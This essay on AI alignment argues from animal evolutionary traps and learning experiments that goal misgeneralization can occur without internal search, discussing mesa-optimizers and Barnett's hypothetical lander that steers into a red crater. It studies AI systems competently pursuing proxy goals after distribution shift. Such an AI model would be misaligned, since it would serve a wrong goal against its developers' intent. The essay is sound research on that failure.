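# Animal proxy failures as evidence that goal misgeneralization needs no internal search

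## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Mayflies find water by detecting the horizontally polarized light that a smooth water surface reflects. Dry asphalt also reflects this light, so mayflies near streams lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die, as Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics reported in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (1998).

Biologists call a case like this an evolutionary trap, in which a formerly reliable cue leads an animal into a harmful choice after its environment has changed. AI safety researchers describe a similar failure, in which a program uses the skills it learned in training to pursue the wrong goal in a situation its training did not cover. The best-known account, from 2019, is mainly about programs that have learned to plan, but nothing in the mayfly's behaviour suggests planning. If an insect that merely responds to a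 cue can fail in this way, perhaps a trained program can too, and researchers who look only for planning would miss it.

### The basic vocabulary

Developers choose a *training objective* for a machine-learning system, which is a criterion for scoring candidate systems. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers until the score is high, so developers do not write its behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the training objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does. The mayfly was shaped by natural selection, which kept some of its ancestors' traits and discarded others. In the animal comparison, the training objective is therefore replaced by *fitness*, an organism's expected contribution of gene copies to later generations.

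A *proxy* is a feature or target that was correlated with the training objective during selection or training but need not stay correlated with it. The mayfly's proxy is horizontally polarized light. When nearly every large surface that reflected such light was water, a rule for finding polarized light and a rule for finding water would have sent a female to the same places. Asphalt reflects such light too, so the two rules can now send her to different places. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change *distribution shift*, meaning that a system now acts in conditions different from those in which it took shape. A road beside a creek is also a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the training objective require different actions. Without distinguishing situations, an observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell which of the two a system is pursuing.

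A distribution shift can cause a *capability failure*, in which a system gets stuck or moves at random and no goal explains what it does. It can also cause *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system keeps its capabilities but uses them toward something other than the training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert partner. When its view of the world was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles, but it followed the new partner and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

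Mayflies on asphalt also appear to function normally. Kriska and colleagues watched six species near a creek outside Budapest, and all six behaved above the asphalt road as they did above the water.

A *behavioural goal* is a goal that an observer ascribes to a system because it predicts what the system does, without claiming that the system represents it. A mayfly can have polarized light as a behavioural goal without thinking about polarized light. Shah and colleagues use "goal" in this sense, and their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require any particular internal process.

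### What counts as internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* only if it searches a space of candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A route planner, for example, generates routes, computes the length of each and returns the shortest. *Internal search* means this kind of process, in which a system generates possible actions or plans, scores them and picks one.

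Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so. Its designer did the searching earlier, by considering possible caps. Hubinger and colleagues put most image classifiers in the same class, since they are optimized by training but don't optimize anything themselves.

A reflex does not meet the definition for the same reason. Suppose that a female mayfly follows a rule to descend and lay her eggs wherever the light from below is strongly horizontally polarized. (Real mayflies may or may not work this way.) The rule has a condition and an action. It does not generate candidate sites, such as a road, a pond and a creek, so there is nothing to score, and no part of it represents surviving offspring. *Reflexive behaviour* is behaviour that a cue triggers without any representation of the outcome. Natural selection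 did, in a loose sense, search through many ancestral rules and keep the ones that worked, but that search happened outside the insect, over generations, just as the designer's search happened outside the cap.

Training sometimes produces a system that itself performs search. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the learning algorithm that produced it. The usual reason to expect one, given in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that a model that must handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by planning an answer than by memorizing a good output for each. The danger is that the mesa-optimizer's objective has to match the training objective only on the training data. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training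 is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably head for the red objects.

The behavior in that story doesn't require a planner, because a simple rule for approaching red things would produce the same trip. Hubinger and colleagues partly conceded this in a footnote. They wrote that they were assuming search gives a system enough structure for coherent goals, and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for this.

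The comparison with evolution also comes from their paper. On their account, plants only carry out heuristics that selection has fixed in advance, while human brains plan, and people who decide not to have children are planning for something other than fitness. They offered this as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. The argument from animals uses the same analogy, but its cases are organisms that, like plants, follow fixed heuristics instead of planning, and it concerns what happens to them when the world changes.

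### Barnett's objection

Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett, who had designed a small maze game for studying such failures, argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the new term left out too much. Barnett observed that people, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, hardly fit the definition. A person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives and relies mostly on heuristics, and there is little reason to think that the brain checks the alternatives against an explicit objective.

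This part of the case is weak because a system may go without search most of the time and still do its damage by searching. A commenter gave the example of a prisoner who lives like any other for 23 hours a day and spends one hour working on an escape. For the prison's architect, that prisoner is almost as great a risk as one who thinks only about escaping. People clearly plan some of the time, so their failures cannot show what happens in systems that never plan.

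Barnett's maze game is better evidence. The agent earns reward for opening chests and needs keys to open them, so going to the nearest key is a good proxy for reward. A small feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, could do this by following the wall when no key is in sight and moving toward a key when one is. The agent would appear to want keys and to choose whatever gets it more of them, but the only selection would be a final step that picks the move with the largest output number. One could call that a search over a handful of moves, but it would be a very minimal one, because the network computes those numbers without predicting outcomes or using a stored objective.

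Barnett proposed the term *malign generalization* instead, borrowing it from Hjalmar Wijk. It covers any case in which a system trained on one objective produces an outcome in use so bad that its makers would have preferred it to fail completely. This definition does not require search, but it requires a degree of harm that goal misgeneralization does not. Commenters pressed for a realistic example of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer, and Barnett admitted to not having argued that point adequately.

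Two replies in the same discussion narrowed the disagreement. One of the 2019 paper's authors was happy to give up the claim that learned agents are well described as optimizers, and keep only the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward. Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, sorted the worries into three levels. At the most general level, a system generalizes badly in some way. At the middle level, it behaves badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, whatever its internal structure. At the most specific level, it contains an explicit search algorithm, a world model and a utility function. Shah worried about the middle case, which is the one relevant to mayflies.

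### The lander that steers to red ground

In January 2020 Barnett followed up with a concrete design, the *switch-case agent*. On each pass through a loop, it classifies the state of the world and performs the action sequence stored for that state, without comparing that sequence with any other.

Barnett's example is a spacecraft in the lunar lander game, a standard exercise for reinforcement learning. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, and the agent earns its reward for landing there. In training, however, every pad is also red. The agent might then learn rules like these:

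| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the craft starts with red ground to its left, the right thruster fires slightly harder and the craft drifts left. The loop repeats this correction while the red ground is still to the left. If the craft overshoots, the red ground is now to its right, so the thrusters swap values and the craft comes back. Once the red ground is directly below, both thrusters drop to 35 percent and the craft sinks onto it, which in training is a good landing.

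If the pads are now blue and a nearby crater is red, the same small corrections land the craft in the crater, as skilfully as before. Flags still mark the pads, but no rule mentions flags. Barnett imagined this lander and did not train one, so the example shows that such a system is conceivable, but not whether training would produce it.

One can ascribe to the lander either a false belief about pads or a goal of reaching red ground, and its behaviour fits both descriptions. Barnett called it mistaken about where the pad is, but added that it is perfectly right about where the red ground is. More information about the world would not correct the error, because the lander's rules have no way to use it.

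### Is the lander an optimizer after all?

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, was not persuaded. Hubinger argues that the switch-case agent is still an optimizer with a piecewise objective, because the switch statement determines which objective applies in each state. On this view, there is no reason to expect learned objectives to be smooth, and a fixed set of cases is easy enough to identify.

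Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can write down a function that this person maximizes, but it only repeats the instruction. Any behaviour has some objective in this sense. For example, one could treat a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever its source code makes it print.

The disagreement mattered in practice because some researchers hoped to make AI systems safe by finding and checking the objectives inside them. Barnett argued that if a system contains only nested conditions, there may be no objective to find. Hubinger thought a switch statement would be easy to inspect, and worried more about agents whose objectives shift in a feedback loop with their own optimization.

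Barnett has the stronger argument about the lander by the 2019 paper's own standard. The paper defines an optimizer by its internal structure, and the lander's internal structure is a lookup table. The paper also anticipated the piecewise argument, noting that a bottle cap trivially maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

Barnett's larger claim, that switch-case agents could become very competent, is shakier because it relies on letting them call powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. As a reader pointed out, finding a fastest route is search. Barnett replied that the fault would still lie in the outer loop, which calls the subroutine in the wrong situation. That may be so, but the agent still contains internal search, so it supports only the weaker claim that search need not be the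 *source* of the failure. Only the lander without such subroutines bears on the stronger claim that the failure can happen with no search at all.

### How the terms settled, more or less

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and placed it under a broader term, "objective robustness", which concerns whether the goal that fits a model's behaviour stays aligned with the training objective. A model can have or lack objective robustness without being a mesa-optimizer.

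Two papers introduced goal misgeneralization under its present name. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues write that it "can occur without mesa-optimization" and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues likewise state that it can occur without explicit search. Both statements appear in discussions of related work and are not findings. They follow from the papers' definitions, whose criteria are behavioural (Langosco and colleagues add a formal test for goal-directedness) and do not specify a mechanism. The definitions therefore allow goal misgeneralization without search but do not show that it occurs. Langosco and colleagues also caution that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization may become equivalent if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough.

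Papers still differ on how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the two as distinct routes to misaligned goals. *AI Deception* (2025) lists mesa-optimization under goal misgeneralization, which it describes as an AI developing internal objectives and keeping them as persistent goals. Under that definition, a reflex could not misgeneralize a goal because it has no internal objective, and the animal cases would be irrelevant by definition. The argument below depends on the behavioural sense of Langosco and Shah.

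### The argument and its two theses

Animals could supply a real example alongside the hypothetical lander, because a selection process built them and biologists can examine how they work.

1. Some animals act reflexively in the situations at issue: a cue triggers what they do, and no internal search takes place.
2. After a change in their environment, some of these animals remain competent and direct their competence at a proxy, at a cost to fitness. This is goal misgeneralization and not capability failure.
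3. Natural selection resembles training in the respects that matter. Both favour what scored well under past conditions, and neither ensures that the resulting system will serve the criterion once conditions change.
4. Simple reinforcement-learning agents that run no search fail in the same way.
5. So goal misgeneralization can arise, in selected and in trained systems, without internal search.

The claims about reflexes and the kind of failure are enough to reach the conclusion for animals. Extending it to machines depends on the likeness between selection and training, and the claim about simple agents provides a check that does not depend on biology. Each claim can be wrong independently of the others. An insect may do more internal processing than its behaviour suggests, a misplaced egg may be a perceptual error with no goal worth ascribing, and a genome under selection may differ from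 a network in training in the respects that matter to the argument.

The conclusion, called the *occurrence thesis*, is that goal misgeneralization can arise in systems without internal search. One clear case is enough to establish this, and ten doubtful cases would not be a substitute, so the details of particular animals matter more than the number of animals.

People who cite animal traps often also have in mind the *severity thesis*, which holds that optimization strength determines how harmful the failure is but not whether it happens. Optimization strength here means how wide a range of options a system can consider and how well it picks the ones that serve its goal. No single case can support this thesis, because the thesis is about how harm varies with optimization strength. The evidence has to compare weaker optimizers with stronger ones while other things stay roughly equal. A mayfly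 that loses its whole clutch on a road has fared about as badly as a mayfly can, but that doesn't show what a better planner with the same wrong goal would have done.

The occurrence thesis does not establish the second half of the severity thesis either. Even if the failure can happen without search, search might make it more or less common. Hubinger suspected that a system needs optimization before it is capable enough to pose a serious risk, and he could still accept the occurrence thesis in full.

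## How can one tell whether an animal is planning or only reacting?

The argument from animals starts from the claim that some of them act without internal search. Watching an animal in its usual surroundings cannot establish this, because planning and reacting often produce the same behaviour there. A rat may run to a lever because it expects a food pellet, or because the sight of the lever triggers running. Experimenters distinguish the two by changing what the action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

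### Four ways to produce the same action

Psychologists of learning distinguish four kinds of behaviour that matter here. A *reflex*, such as a blink at a puff of air, is inborn. A *Pavlovian response* is an inborn response that spreads to a new cue after the cue has repeatedly preceded something important. For example, a dog salivates at a bell that precedes meat, though the meat arrives whatever the dog does. A *habit* is an action that an animal repeats in a situation because it was rewarded there before. *Goal-directed action*, in psychologists' narrow sense, depends on the animal knowing what the action leads to and on how much it values that outcome now.

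*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes these distinctions in terms of reinforcement learning. In this account, a goal-directed animal searches an explicit model of the task to work out where its possible actions would lead. A habit needs only a stored value for the action, a kind of running average of past reward, and the animal need not know what the reward was. The Pavlovian system also predicts value, but it can respond with only a few rigid actions, mostly approach and withdrawal.

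| Kind of behaviour | What produces the action | Represented outcome? | Internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | An inborn link from stimulus to response | No | No |
| Habit | A stored value for the action | No | No |
| Pavlovian response | A learned prediction and an inborn response | Sometimes | No |
| Goal-directed action | A model of what actions lead to | Yes | Yes, on Dayan and colleagues' account |

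An animal can therefore represent an outcome without searching. It may expect a particular food and still respond in the one way that evolution has linked to expecting food. This response is not strictly a reflex, since the animal represents the outcome, but it would still support the occurrence thesis because no search produces it.

### Spoiling the reward

The standard test for goal-directed action is *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then made one of the two foods repulsive by pairing it with illness. When they gave the rats the lever again, pressing it produced nothing. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

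The lever must deliver no food during the test. Otherwise the rats could learn then that pressing now produces something nasty, and a habit would fade in the same way. The second food rules out the possibility that illness makes rats press less in general. The remaining explanation is that the rats combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. A stored value for pressing could not have produced the result, because nothing had happened at the lever to lower it.

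Even so, this is weak evidence of search. With a single lever, the thought of pressing might remind the rat of the pellet, and disgust might then stop it from pressing. The rat would have represented an outcome, but it would not have generated several plans and compared them. A failure to stop is more informative here. If an animal knows that an outcome has become bad and still acts as before, the process that produces the action does not use the outcome's current value.

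Adams found in 1982 that rats' lever pressing could become insensitive to devaluation of the outcome after prolonged training. So a rat can press a lever with the outcome in mind early in training and out of habit later.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

If a key lights up shortly before grain arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, even though the grain would come anyway. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams tested pigeons with *omission training*, in which any peck at the lit key cancelled the food on that trial, so a bird only had to leave the key alone to be fed. The pigeons pecked less than before, but they kept pecking and lost food as a result.

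Pecking the lit key never earned these birds any grain, so reward for pecking cannot explain why they persisted. The response also doesn't depend on past success at feeding. Chicks force-fed since hatching, which have never pecked at food, also make feeding movements at a lit key that signals food.

The pigeons were sensitive to the rule that pecking cancelled food, but they kept pecking anyway. Schwartz and Williams showed this in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* by comparing two kinds of trial in the same birds. Pecking a red key cancelled food, while pecking a white key made no difference, and the experimenters matched how often food followed each colour. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), pecking could cancel either food or an electric shock, depending on the key's colour. The pigeons pecked when food was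 coming, so they lost it, and did not peck when a shock was coming, so they received it. A bird that chose whether to peck based on the consequences would have done the opposite.

Dayan and colleagues built a small model of how this could happen. The model bird learns from experience that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. It also learns *v*, the average amount of food that follows the light. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the inborn tendency to peck at signs of food counts against what the bird has learned about its actions. Once learning has settled, the probability of holding back is

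p = σ(µ[(1 − ω) − ωv])

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and µ sets how decisively the bird favours the stronger tendency. The term (1 − ω) is the learned case for holding back. The term ωv is the pull toward the key, and it grows with the amount of food the light predicts.

Since the bird eats only when it holds back from pecking, *v* ends up equal to *p*. A bird that holds back more often gets more food, so the light becomes a better sign of food and the urge to peck it gets stronger. If the bird pecks on nearly every trial, food almost stops, the light loses its attraction and the pecking declines. Pecking therefore settles at an intermediate rate. With µ at 5 and ω at 0.2, the model bird almost always holds back. With ω at 0.8, it holds back on only about 40 percent of trials and misses more than half of the available food, even though it has learned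 which action brings food.

Dayan and colleagues chose these weights to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them in pigeons. They suggest ω would normally be high, because approaching signs of food has presumably worked well over evolutionary time. The model still shows that a competent learner can act against its own reward without searching for a rival goal.

Pigeons make two kinds of key peck, which an observer who only counts pecks can't tell apart. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams found that reward affected how often pigeons made long pecks but not how often they made short ones. They proposed that the short pecks come from the bird's normal feeding pattern.

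### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, gave chicks a harder problem than omission training, in which a pigeon has to hold still. The chicks were in a runway where walking toward the food made it move away. A device tracked each chick and moved the food cup in the same direction, but twice as far. If the cup starts 20 centimetres ahead and the chick walks 20 centimetres toward it, the cup ends up 40 centimetres away. If the chick instead walks 20 centimetres away from the cup, the cup moves 40 centimetres and reaches the chick.

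Twenty hungry chicks, less than a week old, faced this arrangement. For twenty others, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they only had to walk farther than usual. In each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the other half saw the surrounding walls move too. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
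|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| The cup and the walls | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched the device off, every group of chicks reached the food on at least 96 percent of trials. The chicks were therefore hungry enough and could walk well enough to reach it, and they failed with the device on because they chased the cup.

Practice did not stop the chicks from chasing the cup, and it eventually made the group that saw only the cup move perform worse. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet. Chicks in this group learned to walk to the tape and eat, but later began turning toward the cup too early, and each early turn set off another chase. One chick in the moving-wall group succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping along the runway with its head up, looking at the tape instead of the food. Whenever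 it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others.

Hershberger explained the chase as a feedback loop. The chick selects something to get closer to, and its legs automatically move to reduce the distance. In the reversed runway, the same correction increases the distance, so the error keeps growing, as it would with a thermostat that turns on the heating when the room is too hot. Dayan and colleagues count the chicks as another case of Pavlovian approach getting in the way, and neither explanation involves the chick comparing routes.

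A chick would also chase the cup if it were planning but assumed that walking toward things brings them nearer. A hundred trials ought to have corrected that assumption in an animal able to learn from them. But these chicks had spent most of their short lives in small, dark cages, so their failure is weak evidence about what a grown hen can do.

### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

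The most famous example of mindless behaviour in an animal rests on much weaker evidence than any of these experiments. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story well known, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

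Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that half its content had been lost in retelling. In 1879, Fabre reported forty repetitions, but he also described another colony of the same species in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three tries. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp, which stopped making the extra visit after four displacements on one day and after seven on another. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

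Later studies also cast doubt on the legend. In work published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve went back into the burrow every time, ten stopped doing so and pulled the prey in, five stopped looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Repeating the visit may also be useful. Brockmann thought it helped keep prey from getting stuck in the tunnel, and Walter Teschner had earlier observed that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round.

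Keijzer is right that the evidence does not show an insect trapped in an endless loop, but it doesn't show a planning insect either, since a response that weakens slightly with each failure would also stop after four or five tries. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends found that a related wasp, *Ammophila*, inspects each of several nests and adjusts how many caterpillars it brings to each. The effect of an inspection can last into the next day. That takes memory, which is more than most people would expect of a reflex, but a rule that matches deliveries to the state of the larva could produce this behavior without comparing any plans. A planner with a reason to inspect the burrow would also repeat the visit, so *Sphex* is a poor example of an animal that clearly does not search.

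### A spider that takes the long way round

Even an animal with a small brain may plan. *Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. In laboratory tests by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson in the 1990s, a spider on a raised perch could see its prey and two possible paths, only one of which reached it. The spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey before taking either path. The spiders still tended to choose the path that reached the prey, even when that path first led away from it.

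Hershberger's chicks failed to move away from food in order to reach it. Simple attraction to a visible cue cannot explain the spiders' success at a similar task, because the prey is hidden during the walk and approaching it directly would be a mistake. The spider seems to choose its path while it scans the scene from the perch, before it starts walking.

Later work on where the spiders look suggested a simple mechanism. The spider follows a path with its eyes, starting from the prey, and turns back when it meets a gap, so it ends up looking mostly at the unbroken path. One could call this a scanning rule that leaves the spider facing the right way, or could equally well call it a search with the eyes, since the spider inspects two candidates, drops the one that fails and takes the other. Anyone whose argument depends on the absence of search therefore has to establish that absence for each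 behaviour, and cannot infer it from the animal being a spider or an insect.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The tests so far identify animals that fail to adjust. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes rats that adjusted immediately to a situation they had never met. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube put water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

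After at least 50 such pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave 12 rats two drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salt water. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared that day and sniffed and nibbled it, although the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, their attraction to the salt lever largely disappeared.

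Steven Byrnes (2020), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* that a system that knows about reward only from past rewards could not instantly revalue the lever as the rats did. This rules out habits, since every past encounter with the lever had been bad, and also planners that estimate an outcome's value from experience. At the time, Byrnes described the rats as following a foresighted plan, which would make instant revaluation a sign of search.

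The apparatus is evidence against that reading. As Byrnes later pointed out, the tube delivered salt whatever the rat did, so nibbling the lever never produced any. The rat was approaching a sign of something it now needed, much as the pigeons pecked at a sign of grain, rather than taking a step toward an outcome.

In Robinson and Berridge's formula for the change, the brain adds log κ to the lever's learned value without comparing actions. Here κ reflects the body's current state. When κ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the lever remains repulsive, while a large enough κ makes the sum positive. The boost cannot apply to every cue, however, or the rats would also have gone to the lever that predicted nothing. Something in the brain has to register that this lever predicts salt, so Robinson and Berridge hold that the rats used a memory of the taste, though not a memory that it was good.

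Byrnes (2024) gives a similar account in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which replaces the earlier post. One part of the brain learns to predict that salt is coming. An inborn circuit in an older part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, assigns that prediction a positive value if the body lacks salt. Byrnes also allows for a more mundane explanation, that the rats had sometimes eaten slightly salty food when they were slightly short of salt, and generalized from that. Instant revaluation does not require search on any of these accounts. If the taste memory is real, revaluation does require a represented outcome, which is why the table above says "sometimes" for Pavlovian responses.

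### What a failed test leaves open

An animal can fail a test of planning because it doesn't know a relevant fact. Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the lever only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. The others may have been able to take an outcome's value into account but not have known that sugar water is better when they are thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats that were less hungry than in training pressed as much as ever for food pellets, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A failed devaluation test rules out outcome-guided action only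 if the animal has had a chance to learn that the outcome's value has changed.

A test for planning can also mislead when the animal passes it. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats a lever opened the salt door, and for others it opened the plain one, while the other door opened by itself. When the experimenters later induced a craving for salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, though pressing had brought salt to only one of them. How much they pressed still depended on the craving and on how much salt water they had encountered in that cage. An experimenter who tested only the rats whose lever had opened the salt door might well have concluded that they were planning. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that pressing the lever was an obvious outlet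 for their excitement.

Omission training has a different limitation. If a bird keeps pecking when pecking cancels food, the consequences do not fully control the peck, but the bird may still have another system that could get the answer right and is being overruled by an inborn response. Dayan and colleagues cite the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the far side of a bent fence. A dog released at some distance from the food ran round the fence and ate. When released close to the food, it ran straight at the fence and got nothing. The dog could evidently make the detour, since it did so from farther back, but something else controlled its behavior near the food.

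The occurrence thesis requires only a harmful behaviour that search does not produce. A pigeon's pecking at a key when pecking cancels its food is one example, and it counts whether or not the pigeon can plan in other situations. Evidence about a wild animal misled by an artificial object therefore has to concern the particular response that the object triggers.

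## Which animal failures are known to happen without planning?

Biologists have described many evolutionary traps but have rarely investigated whether the trapped animal was planning. Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, noted that researchers had focused more on documenting traps than on the sensory or cognitive mechanisms behind them. Some of the best-known cases are therefore poor evidence about the mechanism that caused them.

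The best evidence that a failure involves no planning comes from tracing the behaviour from the sensor to the muscle or motor and finding no step that compares alternatives. A simple rule is also good evidence, though weaker, if it reproduces an animal's movements and correctly predicts what the animal will do in new conditions. Often biologists know only which cue misleads the animal, and sometimes they have only a few sightings of an animal doing something foolish.

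### Bacteria that chase sugar they cannot digest

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium, not an animal, but natural selection shaped it too, and biologists understand how it steers better than they understand how any animal does. It swims toward certain sugars and amino acids. Biologists once commonly assumed it was responding to a chemical's benefit, such as the energy from digesting a sugar.

Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, showed in 1969 that bacteria can be attracted to chemicals they cannot digest. Hazelbauer, a former student in Adler's laboratory, recounts the work in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2012). Adler tested chemical relatives of galactose that the bacteria could not digest, and mutant bacteria that could not digest galactose or even concentrate it inside the cell. The bacteria still swam toward the chemicals, which showed that they were responding to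 the molecules themselves, whether or not they benefited from them.

The laboratory's standard test dated from the 1880s. An experimenter puts a glass tube holding one microlitre of a chemical into a suspension of bacteria. The chemical diffuses out, and the experimenter measures how many cells gather in the tube.

Outside the laboratory, molecules that attract the bacteria usually come with food, so following them helps the bacteria feed. On a plate of soft agar that contains amino acids, the growing cells use up the serine near them first and then the aspartate. Each time, they swim outward after what is left, which produces expanding rings. Mutants that cannot follow the chemicals stay at the centre.

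Later work traced the whole pathway. A cell alternates between straight runs and tumbles, which leave it pointing in a random new direction. Rotating filaments called flagella drive it, and they turn counterclockwise during a run and clockwise during a tumble. The steps between the receptor and the motor are as follows:

1. A protein called CheA passes phosphate groups to a second protein, CheY.
2. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motor and makes it turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
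3. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often.
4. A slower chemical change to the receptors brings CheA back to its earlier level of activity.

The slower change lags by about four seconds, so the cell compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. It tends to keep going while the concentration rises.

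The evidence against internal search here is about as strong as biology can provide. The cell tries a direction only by swimming in it, and nothing inside the cell represents a direction it has not taken, so it has no candidates to score before it acts. One could call the swimming itself a search, since the cell tries directions and stays longer with the good ones.

The bacteria are a weaker example of harm, because Adler studied what they detect and did not measure what they lose by swimming toward a useless sugar. Adler also created the mismatch with laboratory chemicals and mutants, whereas most of the cases below involve objects that animals come across in the wild.

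### Insects that turn their backs to lamps

*Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that insects gather at lamps because a nearby lamp disrupts their sense of which way is up. This is a simpler cause than those proposed in two earlier explanations, that insects head for the light as they would for a gap in the leaves, or that they mistake the lamp for the moon and try to navigate by it.

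Most flying insects keep their backs toward the brightest part of what they see, a reflex called the *dorsal light response*. Throughout the history of insect flight, that has been the sky, even at night, so the reflex kept insects upright. It is especially useful to small insects, which cannot rely on gliding to stay level. Most of their other senses detect how fast they are rotating, not which way up they are.

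An insect's wings push it mostly in the direction its back faces. If a lamp shines from one side, the insect tilts its back toward the lamp, and some of the force that was holding it up now pushes it sideways. Its path bends, and it may begin to circle. An insect flying away from the lamp pitches upward, climbs steeply and stalls. One that flies over the lamp turns upside down and dives.

Fabian and colleagues saw all three patterns in Costa Rica, where they made 477 recordings with paired high-speed cameras. In the laboratory, they glued reflective markers to dragonflies and moths and tracked the tilt of their bodies over 538 flights. Common darter dragonflies banked at a median angle of 12 degrees under even ceiling light and 44 degrees near a lamp. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp's direction, whereas attraction would have taken them straight toward it.

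If the reflex traps insects, the same lamp should do no harm when its light comes from above, like light from the sky. The researchers pointed an ultraviolet lamp up at a white sheet overhead, and insects flew normally underneath. When they pointed it down at a sheet on the ground, insects flipped over and crashed. They then tested small insects from 13 families in a clear tank. With ultraviolet light from below, all except *Drosophila* fruit flies crashed soon after take-off.

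The insects that crashed included honeybees, which can learn routes and return to remembered places. As with Köhler's dogs at the fence, the failure does not mean that the animal cannot do anything cleverer.

Fabian and colleagues also simulated an insect that could not plan. At every instant, it corrected its posture in proportion to three errors: how far its back pointed away from the lamp, how far its back pointed away from true vertical, and how far its body pointed away from its direction of travel. With the same settings, the simulated insect circled, stalled or flipped over depending on where it started. In 300 five-second runs with random settings, most stayed near the lamp, and the median change in distance was close to zero. When the researchers removed the response to the lamp, the simulated insects moved away at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

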